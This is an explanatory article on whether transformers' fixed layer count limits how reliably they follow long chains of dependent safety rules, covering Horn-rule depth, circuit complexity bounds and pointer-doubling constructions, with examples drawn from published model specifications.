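# Does limited reasoning depth make long chains of safety rules unreliable in transformers?

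## What is a chain of safety rules, and what does depth mean?

Nearly all current large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a type of neural network. The companies that build and deploy these models write rules about what to refuse, whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and how to treat children. Many of these rules depend on one another. For example, one rule may classify a user as a minor, another may limit what minors can ask, and an exception may lift the limit when someone's life is in danger. A rule chain is a series of rules in which the conclusion of one is a condition of the next.

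Following a chain of rules requires taking steps in a fixed order. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of these steps before it has to output a token. Language models may therefore comply with short chains but fail on long ones because of their architecture, no matter how well they are trained.

### How a transformer writes text

Text goes into the model as tokens, which are small units such as a word or part of a word (as described in OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec*, 2025). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer performs two operations. First, in attention, each position in the text collects information from other positions (in most chat models, only from earlier ones). Then a small network reworks the list at each position separately. The output of one layer is the input of the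 next. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

This run through all the layers is a single pass, and it yields one token. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and an easy question gets as many as a hard one. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained a small model on logic problems. Its main version had eight layers; commercial models have many more. Each layer processes every position at the same time, but the fifth layer cannot start until the fourth has finished, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another's results.

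After the model produces a token, the software adds it to the text and runs the stack again to produce the next one. When the model writes out its reasoning, also called chain of thought, each intermediate conclusion comes back as input to the lowest layer, and the next pass can start from it. Two hundred tokens of reasoning mean two hundred extra passes before the answer. Unwritten reasoning has to fit inside a single pass, so a chatbot that opens its reply with "Sure" or "I'm sorry" without reasoning first has done most of its rule-following by the time that word appears.

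According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, while newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Some OpenAI models write their reasoning in a hidden message, and users and developers see at most a summary of it.

### Horn rules and forward chaining

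Logicians can write rules that feed into one another as Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B and ... then C", with one conclusion and no negation. A fact is a statement that holds from the start. Forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In one of Vompa and Tammet's worked examples, statements 0 and 2 are facts, 0 and 2 together imply 4, and 4 implies 3. Forward chaining reaches 4 in the first round and 3 in the second, so 3 has a depth of two.

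Rule depth is the number of rule applications that must follow one another before the question has an answer. Facts have depth zero. For a conclusion that follows from conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$d(\text{conclusion}) = 1 + \max\big(d(c_1), \dots, d(c_n)\big),$$

and where several rules lead to the same conclusion, the shallowest route counts. The maximum matters here. A rule with three conditions does not cost three steps if forward chaining can establish all three in the same round.

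Take a health-information assistant that a company offers to the public. It has five rules:

1. An account that a school issued belongs to a minor.
2. A minor gets restricted mode.
3. In restricted mode, a dosing question requires a guardian's consent.
4. If a question requires consent and no consent is on file, the assistant declines.
5. An emergency overrides the refusal.

A student on a school account asks how many paracetamol tablets to take for a headache, and there is no consent on file. Forward chaining then runs as follows.

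| Round | What holds at the start of the round | What the round adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | School account | The user is a minor |
| 2 | The user is a minor | Restricted mode is on |
| 3 | Restricted mode, dosing question | The question requires consent |
| 4 | Consent required, none on file | The assistant declines |

The rule depth is four. No reordering helps, because each round needs what the previous one produced.

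Horn rules have no "not", so they can't directly express that consent is missing. The simplest fix is for the platform to supply "no consent on file" as a fact. A statement that does not follow from the rules also has a depth, which Vompa and Tammet measure as the number of rounds until forward chaining runs out of new conclusions. If the student's mother has given consent, the rules still yield "minor", "restricted mode" and "consent required" and then stop, so it takes three rounds to find out that the rules don't require a refusal.

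Exceptions change the logic more seriously. With Horn rules alone, extra facts can only add conclusions. An exception is a rule that cancels another rule when its own condition holds, so an extra fact can remove a conclusion. Suppose the student adds that a friend has swallowed twenty tablets and will not wake up. The message itself shows an emergency, so rule 5 applies directly and cancels the refusal, whatever the other four rules imply. This case has a depth of one, but an assistant that applied rules 1 to 4 correctly could still turn the student away if it forgot rule 5.

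The reasoning gets deeper when the assistant has to infer the emergency. The message might give only a number of tablets and a body weight, from which the assistant has to derive a dose, then an overdose, then an emergency. The exception is then the fourth step in its own chain. If there is no emergency, the assistant has to finish the four-step chain and also rule out the exception, but it can do both in parallel.

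### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Rule depth, the number of rules, the length of the text and the number of transformer layers are separate quantities. A large rulebook tends to be long but need not be deep, although people often assume it is. If an experiment changes two of these quantities at once, researchers cannot tell which one caused a failure.

The health assistant has five rules and a rule depth of four. Its owner could add a hundred flat prohibitions (no diagnoses from photographs, no brand recommendations) and the depth would stay at four, so the number of rules is a poor guide to depth. Vompa and Tammet note that long paths become exponentially rarer with length in randomly generated rule sets, so they had to deliberately balance their problems by depth. Few of the rules in a long list of prohibitions feed into others, so the list is shallow for much the same reason,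 even though people don't write safety policies at random.

The length of a rulebook depends on its wording. A lawyer could spread the same five rules over forty pages of definitions, which would make them harder to find but add no steps to the chain. A model has the same number of layers whatever rulebook it gets. Layers and rule steps don't match one to one, because a layer can work on many rules in parallel, and a single rule step may take several layers if the model has to locate the rule, check its conditions and record the result.

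Vompa and Tammet varied these quantities separately. They trained models on problems with at most 30 distinct statements and a depth of at most six. In testing, they raised these limits to 60 statements and a depth of twelve, both separately and together. They also compared models with different numbers of layers. Tests on natural-language policies are rarely this well controlled.

### Where the rules are when the model answers

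The depth a model has to handle depends on where its rules are. Some rules are learned in training. OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, and Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its equivalent document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses. A chain that appears thousands of times in training can collapse into a single step. Instead of deriving "minor", "restricted mode" and "consent required", the model may have learned that a dosing question from a school account without consent gets a refusal. The risk is that it has learned something slightly different that gave the same answers in training. OpenAI lists this among the reasons its models do not yet fully match the Spec.

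Other rules are in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company or an outside developer places before the conversation. A model may never have seen these rules before, in which case it has no learned shortcut for combining them and must connect them while answering. If limited depth causes trouble, it is most likely to do so with these rules.

Rules can also go to a separate checking model, often called a guardrail, which takes a policy and a conversation and reports violations. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with 61,699 rules, or about 21 per policy. The simplest policies contain only rules that a checker can judge one at a time. Harder ones add exception rules, which waive another rule in certain circumstances, and conditional rules, which impose extra requirements in others. In one case, a chatbot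 advises a user on using a named person's social-media posts without mentioning that this is not legal advice, which would normally be a violation. Pressure from an editor with a deadline triggers an exception that waives this rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has cleared it. The chatbot does not, so it violates the exception. The case is roughly two steps deep, because a checker has to identify that the exception applies before it can apply the right standard.

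Ordinary software can also do some of the steps. If the health company's login system recognises school accounts and switches on restricted mode, the language model starts from "restricted mode is on" and has two steps left instead of four.

### How deeply published rules nest

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document meant to govern their models' behaviour. Neither document is written as Horn rules, so any figure for its depth is an estimate that depends on how finely one divides the prose.

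The Model Spec has the clearer chain structure. It gives every instruction a level of authority: root (fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation), then system, developer, user and guideline. Text from tools and web pages has no authority of its own. According to OpenAI, an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with an *applicable* instruction at a higher level. This test is recursive because, to know whether a user's request applies, the model has to know whether the developer's conflicting instruction applies, which can depend on a system instruction, which can depend on a root rule. Working down from the root, the model reaches the user's request in three steps. If the user has told it to follow instructions in a web page, it needs a fourth step to decide whether to act on them, because they have authority only if an applicable instruction grants it.

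OpenAI's rules for teenagers provide a concrete example similar to the health assistant. A ChatGPT user of unclear age might ask the model to skip the warnings and do what a web page says about combining certain drugs.

1. OpenAI is not confident about the user's age, so the user gets the under-18 experience. The company described this default in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).
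2. In the under-18 experience, the model takes extra care with dangerous substances.
3. That safeguard outranks the user's instruction to skip the warnings, so the instruction does not apply.
4. The web page had authority only through the user's instruction, so the model ignores what the page tells it to do.

That is a rule depth of four. Under the rules, the model also urges teenagers to contact emergency services or crisis resources when a risk is imminent. OpenAI was introducing a separate age-prediction model when it published these rules. Where that model does the first step, the chat model has only three left.

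The current Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI did move one rule, on controlling side effects, from the root level to the user level, which changes who can override it but doesn't add a level to the hierarchy.

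Rule depth is harder to count in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the document at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt. But much of it sets out principles that Claude is supposed to weigh against one another. Azar described it as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on help with bioweapons. A hard constraint like that is about one step deep. Weighing principles can be difficult because it means considering many things together, but rule depth does not measure that difficulty.

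The constitution does contain some short chains. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes one passage, which requires Claude always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, "even if it cannot go into more detail than this". Suppose a tutoring company restricts Claude to school subjects, and a pupil writes that a friend has taken too many pills. Medicine is outside the permitted subjects (one step), so Claude gives no detailed medical answer (two steps). Because a life is at risk, Claude must still give the referral or basic safety information. This exception is narrower than the health assistant's because it guarantees a minimum and leaves the restriction on further detail in place.

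Counted this way, the published rules nest between one and about four steps deep, though a finer count could plausibly find five. They are this shallow partly because their writers flatten them. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI explains that a model could in theory derive many default behaviours from higher principles, but that doing so as it responds is impractical and makes the model less predictable, so the company writes the answers down. Real deployments probably go deeper than the public documents, because developers add their own policies to the Spec and a long conversation can add instructions that revise earlier ones. OpenAI also says that the Spec leaves out some of its internal policy distinctions.

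### A strong claim and a weak one

The worry about depth comes in two forms, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

The strong form of the claim is that, for any transformer with a given number of layers, there is some rule depth beyond which it must get some rule chains wrong in a single pass, however much training it has had. Theory supports a claim of this kind. Vompa and Tammet cite results that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, models with a bounded number of layers cannot perfectly solve Horn-rule problems directly. These results don't rule out a model that is nearly always right, or one that writes out its steps. They also concern problems that can grow without limit, so a company with one unchanging rulebook and a short list of possible situations could in principle have its model memorise every answer.

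The weak form is that failures become more frequent as rule depth grows, with the number of rules and the length of the text held constant. This could be true even if there is no hard limit on depth. If a model applies each rule correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without an error about 92 percent of the time and twenty steps about 67 percent of the time. A model that writes down every step could show the same decline. The strong form could be true but matter little in practice, if models hit the limit at a depth of forty and real policies went no deeper than five.

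Experiments can help to distinguish a limit set by the layers from accumulating mistakes. The clearest sign of a layer limit would be accuracy that holds up to a certain depth and then drops towards guessing. The drop would come later in models with more layers and disappear when the model may write out its steps. A gradual decline that changes little with more layers, or with written reasoning, would point to accumulating mistakes.

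## What can a transformer not work out in a single pass?

The strong form of the claim is about how much a transformer can compute with a fixed number of layers. Long before transformers existed, theorists asked a similar question about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Their answers also apply to transformers, because a circuit of limited depth can reproduce everything a transformer does in a single pass.

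### Circuits and complexity classes

A circuit receives bits, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level work at the same time, so a circuit's depth is much like a transformer's number of layers.

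A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length $n$, and ask how fast size and depth grow with $n$. A complexity class is the set of problems solvable within given limits on that growth.

AC0 is the smallest of the classes used here. Its circuits have constant depth (the same for every $n$) and polynomial size (no more gates than some fixed power of $n$), and their gates can take any number of inputs. Checking whether a prompt contains a forbidden word is in AC0, because one group of gates can compare every position with the word at once and a single OR gate can then check whether any position matched. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s is not in AC0.

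TC0 adds majority gates, which make it possible to count. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so a TC0 circuit can determine whether moderators flagged more than half of the messages in a conversation. TC0 circuits can also multiply and divide long numbers.

In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. One problem in NC1 is to decide whether a list of $n$ shuffles of five cups returns every cup to where it started. A circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one shuffle remains.

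Theorists define the last three classes by what an ordinary program can do.

- L contains the problems that a program can solve with a working memory of about $\log n$ bits, which is enough to hold a few positions in the text but not to copy it. One example is whether a network of two-way roads connects two towns.
- NL allows the same memory, but the program may guess at every fork, and the answer is yes if some series of guesses succeeds. This covers one-way roads.
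- P contains everything a program can solve in polynomial time, such as working out the output of any circuit whose description it receives.

Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathsf{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0. Any two neighbouring classes in the chain from TC0 upwards could still turn out to be equal.

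### Why a single pass fits into TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate a single pass of a transformer. They assumed that the model stores at most $c \log n$ bits at each position, where $n$ is the number of input tokens and $c$ is a constant. That is enough to record a few positions in the text, but far too little to summarise all of it.

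The proof uses a lookup table. A function that reads only $c \log n$ bits has at most $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all, with one AND gate for each row of the table and an OR gate for each output bit. This circuit has polynomial size and depth three, however complicated the function is. The method covers everything a transformer does with one or two positions at a time. It does not cover sums over all positions, so the circuit also needs gates that can count. With suitable rounding, a TC0 circuit can add $n$ numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits each in constant depth, written $d_\oplus$.

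The circuit reproduces one layer as follows:

1. It looks up an attention score for every pair of positions, all at once (depth 3).
2. It adds up the scores for each position ($d_\oplus$).
3. It multiplies the content of each position by its share of the total score, again by lookup (3).
4. It adds up the weighted contents ($d_\oplus$).
5. It looks up the output of the small network at each position (3).

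A layer therefore costs $9 + 2d_\oplus$ levels. With three more levels for reading the tokens, a transformer with $D$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,D.$$

Since $n$ does not appear in this formula, the circuit for a million-token prompt is larger than the one for a thousand-token prompt, but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one simple program can generate the circuits for all lengths. Without that condition, the circuit for each length could have answers to an unsolvable problem built in.

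This result is called the parallelism tradeoff. Transformers can be trained efficiently at large scale because they process all positions at once, but any equally parallel architecture would probably have a similar limit. The limit covers only a single pass, so it no longer applies once the model reads back what it has written.

### How much the details of the model matter

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the bound still holds even if the number of bits of precision grows as a power of $n$.

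Fewer digits make the limit tighter. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, often 16, and rounds as it calculates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models a transformer that rounds after every addition and proves that its single pass fits into AC0. Such a model eventually cannot count any higher by adding ones. With two significant digits, 100 plus 1 rounds to 100. Rounding also never reverses the order of two totals, so if the same number is added repeatedly, the running total settles down and cannot keep alternating between two values, as tracking odd and even would require.

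This second bound may have little effect at realistic lengths. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) calculated how many tokens a model can spread its attention over evenly before the weights round to zero. The limit is about $10^8$ tokens in the standard 16-bit format, about $10^{42}$ in bfloat16, and only about 2,048 in an 8-bit format. They consider logarithmic precision the more realistic assumption because transformers have learned counting tasks that the fixed-precision theory rules out.

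How rounding affects the TC0 bound is still not fully settled. Chiang assumed that the model adds all the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues left open whether the bound holds for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision if the model rounds after every addition.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the upper bounds are exact for padded transformers, which receive a polynomial number of blank filler tokens after the input and can use them as extra working space. At fixed depth, padded transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 with constant precision and exactly those in TC0 with logarithmic precision. Provided that each position can store at least about $\log n$ bits, the problems they can solve depend only on depth and numerical precision, not on width or the type of attention, and raising precision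 beyond logarithmic makes no difference. Making a model wider without adding layers therefore cannot take it past TC0.

### Where different rule sets fall

To apply these bounds to rules, researchers look for complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be converted into it very simply. If TC0 circuits could solve one complete problem, they could solve every problem in the class.

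Safety rules can contain nested conditions, such as "decline if the user is a minor and not (a guardian has consented or the question is about first aid)". Even if the prompt supplies every fact, deciding whether an arbitrarily nested combination of "and", "or" and "not" is true is NC1-complete. Samuel Buss proved this in 1987, and Chiang applies the result to transformers. If the nesting has a fixed maximum depth, the problem is in AC0, because a circuit can use a few levels for each layer of brackets.

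Kousha Etessami proved in 1997 that deciding which of two items comes first in an unbranched chain is L-complete when the links are listed in shuffled order. Imagine a policy with a thousand clauses of the form "if clause 14 applies, so does clause 3", where each clause leads to at most one other and no two lead to the same one. We want to know whether clause 14 eventually triggers clause 80. If the clauses appear in chain order, a shallow circuit can check in parallel that each one starts where the previous one ended. If they are scattered, the obvious method is to follow one link at a time, which takes many steps but very little memory, because the program has to remember only the current clause.

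The problem moves up to NL when rules still have one condition each but a condition can trigger several rules. Being a minor might switch on restricted mode, turn off location sharing and require a plainer style, each of which could trigger more rules. Checking whether a fact leads to a given conclusion is then the same as checking whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets, a problem known to be NL-complete since the 1970s.

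Deciding what follows from a set of Horn rules is P-complete when rules can have several conditions. A rule that requires both "restricted mode is on" and "the question is about dosing" may depend on two separate chains of inference, so a program can no longer follow one chain and discard everything else. Merrill and Sabharwal list this problem among those that a transformer cannot solve exactly in a single pass, assuming TC0 is smaller than P.

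| Rule set | Class | A single pass must eventually fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Nested and/or/not conditions, all facts given | NC1-complete | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Unbranched chain in shuffled order | L-complete | TC0 ≠ L |
| Branching rules with one condition each | NL-complete | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Horn rules with several conditions | P-complete | TC0 ≠ P |

The assumptions get weaker further down the table. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from every larger class, and all four limits hold. The limit on Horn rules is the safest, because it needs only one of the inclusions between TC0 and P to be strict.

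### A long list of exceptions is easy

Lawyers and policy writers often stack exceptions, as in "the rule applies if A1, unless A2, unless A3," and so on. A model can use a shortcut to evaluate these nested exceptions if it can observe every condition directly and the conditions appear in order. The rule applies exactly when the first false condition is at an even position. If no condition is false, the position just past the end of the list counts as the first false one.

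To see why, suppose that there are $k$ conditions, and let $R_i$ stand for "the part of the rule that starts at $A_i$ takes effect". Then

$$R_i = A_i \text{ and not } R_{i+1}, \qquad R_{k+1} = \text{false}.$$

Let $j$ be the position of the first false condition, or $k+1$ if there is none. Then $R_j$ is false. All the earlier conditions are true, so each earlier $R$ is the opposite of the one after it. This makes $R_{j-1}$ true, $R_{j-2}$ false, and so on. $R_1$, the rule as a whole, is therefore true exactly when $j$ is even.

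Suppose the health assistant declines a dosing question if it comes from a school account (A1), unless a consent form is on file (A2). The form doesn't count if it has expired (A3), unless the school has extended it (A4).

| Case | True conditions | First false position | Shortcut | Reading the rule in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School account, no form | A1 | 2 (even) | Decline | Nothing lifts the refusal |
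| School account, valid form | A1, A2 | 3 (odd) | Do not decline | The form lifts the refusal |
| School account, expired form, extension | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 5 (odd) | Do not decline | The extension revives the form, which lifts the refusal |

Logicians can write the shortcut as one short formula, in which $i$ and $j$ are positions in the list:

$$\exists i\,\big[\,i \text{ is even},\ A_i \text{ is false, and } A_j \text{ is true for every } j < i\,\big]$$

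The formula keeps the same length and nesting depth as the list grows. It needs only "there is", "for every", a comparison of positions and a check for even numbers, which puts the problem in AC0. Svete and colleagues proved that constant-precision padded transformers match AC0, so a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of any length.

Tracking the cups in a shell game is NC1-complete, even though the shuffles, like the conditions in an exception list, appear in order and in full view. One false condition in an exception list makes everything after it irrelevant, whereas every shuffle affects the final arrangement, and its effect on a particular cup depends on all the shuffles before it. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, no better than guessing one of five.

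The difficulty therefore comes from conclusions that depend on earlier conclusions, with no shortcut to replace the steps in between, and not from nesting alone. An exception list becomes hard if its conditions must be worked out from other rules, for example if the assistant needs a chain of rules to find out whether a consent form has expired. It also becomes hard if the exceptions are scattered through a document and refer to one another by number, because finding the first false condition then means following links, as in the shuffled chain.

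### Did any of the assumptions fall in 2026?

All four limits in the table of rule sets depend on separations between complexity classes that theorists believe but had not proved at the start of 2026. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, March 2026) still described whether TC0 equals NC1 as a major open question.

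AI systems then settled several famous problems in complexity theory, but the best-known results do not separate these classes. In October, OpenAI released a proof that L = RL = BPL, which is discussed in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). This means that randomness does not let programs with logarithmic memory solve more problems. The proof does not separate L from TC0 below it or from NL and P above it.

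In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply instead of handling bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof does not supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to his post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would show that a single pass cannot solve every problem in NP, but it would not settle the limits on rule sets, because TC0 and P could still be equal.

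The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a basic logic problem requires exponential time. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that he raised it to 96 after VP ≠ VNP. The refutation has no direct bearing on TC0, but it gives some reason for caution about hardness assumptions that seem safe.

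### Limits that need no assumption

Some limits on transformers hold however these classes are related. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows the simplest case, in which a single layer cannot reliably look up a value in one table and use it to look up another in a second table (function composition) when the tables are large compared with the layer.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends this to several layers. The prompt contains $L$ functions as tables, followed by a query. Each lookup after the first needs the value from the previous one, so the task is a rule chain of depth $L$ with very large rules. The paper proves that a model with $L$ layers fails if it is small enough relative to the prompt, while a small model with $L+1$ layers can succeed. A one-layer model can also succeed by writing down $L$ steps.

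The proof depends on the order of the text. The tables appear in reverse order, starting with the one for the last lookup, which is by far the largest. Since attention in most chat models reaches only earlier positions, the model processes the first table without information about which entry it will need, and the table is too big to compress. The model therefore has to look up the entries at the final position, one after another, a layer at a time. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, needs only about $\log L$ layers for the same task.

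Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved a limit for transformers that use one set of weights at every prompt length, whereas Chen and colleagues allow a different model for each length. These transformers round to a fixed precision everywhere except inside the attention sums, and they have no built-in information about position. The task is to decide whether a string consists of a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's, as aabbba consists of three. A transformer with $k$ layers can do this for $k+2$ blocks but not for $k+3$, however wide it is.

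Yang and colleagues also trained models with one to ten layers and tested them on longer strings. Four-layer models scored 100 percent on strings with six blocks but 49 percent on seven, while five-layer models scored 100 percent on seven. This is what one would expect from a layer limit. The ten-layer models fit the theory less well, scoring only 62 percent on twelve blocks, which in theory they can handle.

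The block task is somewhat artificial, because a model that could compare each letter with its neighbour could count the switches. Yang and colleagues proved that depth still adds power when the model has common position encodings such as RoPE, but their experiments used models without them.

For rules that combine "all of these" with "any of these", an unconditional depth limit exists only for monotone threshold circuits, in which making an input true can never make the output false. Liu and colleagues cite a classical result that, for every depth $t$, some condition with $t$ alternating levels of "all" and "any" needs exponentially many gates in such a circuit with only $t-1$ levels. Neither transformers nor safety policies with exceptions are monotone, and non-monotone circuits can compute the same conditions much more easily.

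### From growing inputs to a five-step chain

None of this proves that an existing model must fail on a five-step rule chain. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results apply only to sufficiently large inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve small instances of the same problems. The theorems do not give the input size at which the limits begin to apply.

A five-step chain is easy even by the theory's standards. A circuit can check every rule in parallel, so one round of forward chaining takes a constant number of levels, and five rounds take five times as many. The problem of finding what follows from the rules within five rounds is therefore in AC0, however many rules the policy has. Inference with Horn rules is P-complete only because rule depth can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that for any fixed depth, some transformer can correctly evaluate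 every threshold circuit of that depth written out in its prompt. How many layers a transformer needs for five rounds is a separate question about the model's size.

The unconditional result of Chen and colleagues is also a long way from practical sizes. It applies when

$$H \cdot d \cdot p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $L$ the number of layers. Take a small model with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, so that the left side is 65,536, or $2^{16}$. For just two layers, the exponent on the right is 1/256, and the prompt would need at least $2^{4096}$ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The true threshold may be much lower, but the theorem does not establish that.

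Most of these theorems also allow for a model that is nearly always right. Its rare failures can still matter for safety rules, because an attacker can search for them.

A model can fail at a task even when the task is within the limits. A task is expressible if some setting of the model's weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on small trees of conditions, in which each condition holds if at least two of the three below it do. On trees with three levels and 27 basic facts, accuracy was 79.7 percent. A simple network given only the proportion of true facts scored 80.0 percent, which suggests that the transformer had learned to count true facts and ignore the tree. When training also rewarded correct answers for the smaller branches, accuracy became nearly perfect on trees with three and four levels, which shows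 that four layers were enough for the task.

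## How many rule steps can a given number of layers carry out?

A transformer can carry out a chain of eight rules in fewer than eight layers if each rule has a single condition. Each extra layer can then double the number of steps covered, so eleven layers are in principle enough for a thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rules with several conditions that other rules must first establish. For those, the number of steps probably grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

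### Pointer doubling

Eight rules with one condition each can form a chain: A implies B, B implies C, and so on up to H implies I. A might stand for "a school issued the account", B for "the user is a minor" and C for "restricted mode is on". Deriving I from A one rule at a time takes eight steps.

Pointer doubling, a standard method in parallel computing, is faster. Every statement starts with a pointer to the conclusion one step ahead. In each round, the computer follows all the pointers at once and replaces each with the pointer it finds at the other end. This doubles the distance each pointer covers, from one step to two, then four, then eight. A chain of $k$ steps therefore takes about $\log_2 k$ rounds, or about ten for a thousand steps and twenty for a million.

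Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* how the layers of a transformer can do this. Their test problem, the $k$-hop task, starts from the last token of a text. Each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after it. The model has to name the token it reaches after $k$ hops.

The eight rules become a $k$-hop task if the prompt lists them in reverse as "H I G H F G" and so on down to "A B", and then ends with a lone A. Eight hops lead from that A to I. The order is reversed so that each rule comes after the one it triggers, where attention can reach back to it. The layers divide the work as follows:

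1. Layer 1 copies to each position the token just before it, so the B in "A B" now carries a record that it follows from A.
2. Layer 2 makes the first hop. For the token at each position, it finds the latest earlier conclusion that follows from it, and stores that conclusion and its location.
3. Each later layer goes to the stored location and copies what it finds there, which doubles the length of the jump.

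The table gives the furthest conclusion stored at each position. Where the chain has run out, the entry stays at I.

| Statement at the position | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the question) | B | C | E | I |
| B | C | D | F | I |
| C | D | E | G | I |
| D | E | F | H | I |
| E | F | G | I | I |
| F | G | H | I | I |
| G | H | I | I | I |
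| H | I | I | I | I |

If the chain length is not a power of two, each position needs a second pointer that makes only some of the jumps. For example, thirteen steps can be covered by jumps of 8, 4 and 1, which also fit into five layers.

### The k-hop theorem

In general, Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ hops with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. Five layers are enough for up to 15 hops, and eleven for up to 1,023. The model needs only one attention head (one separate attention operation) per layer, and its width does not have to grow with $k$. Small models that they trained on the task followed the same pattern, with five layers enough for eight hops and six for sixteen.

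Proving that a transformer cannot manage with fewer layers is harder, and the lower bound depends on the one-versus-two cycle conjecture. This conjecture concerns networks of computers that each have a small memory, work separately and exchange messages in rounds. Under the conjecture, such a network needs on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell a single ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$ points. Sanford and colleagues showed that the network can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, and that the ring problem can be rewritten as a $k$-hop task. A transformer that solved long $k$-hop tasks with far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

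This lower bound has little bearing on realistic rule chains. It applies only when the number of hops grows as a power of the text length and the model's width times its number of attention heads stays well below the number of hops. Even small current language models are more than a thousand numbers wide, so a chain of eight or even eight hundred rules falls outside the theorem's range.

Doubling also relies on attention that can reach any earlier position. Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent models such as Mamba, which read a text in order and carry a summary forward, need at least $k$ layers for $k$ hops unless they are very wide. The same is true of transformers that restrict most of their attention to a narrow window of nearby text.

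### Branching rules and the order of the text

A single pointer per statement is enough only if each condition leads to one conclusion. For branching rules, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used a table that records for every pair of statements whether the first leads to the second. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that the rules lead from statement $i$ to statement $j$ in at most $2^\ell$ steps. Then

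$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is some } m \text{ with } B_\ell(i,m) \text{ and } B_\ell(m,j).$$

Each update takes two layers, one to test every possible midpoint $m$ and one to check whether any worked. Setting up the table and reading off the answer takes another 18 layers, so $n$ statements need $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers.

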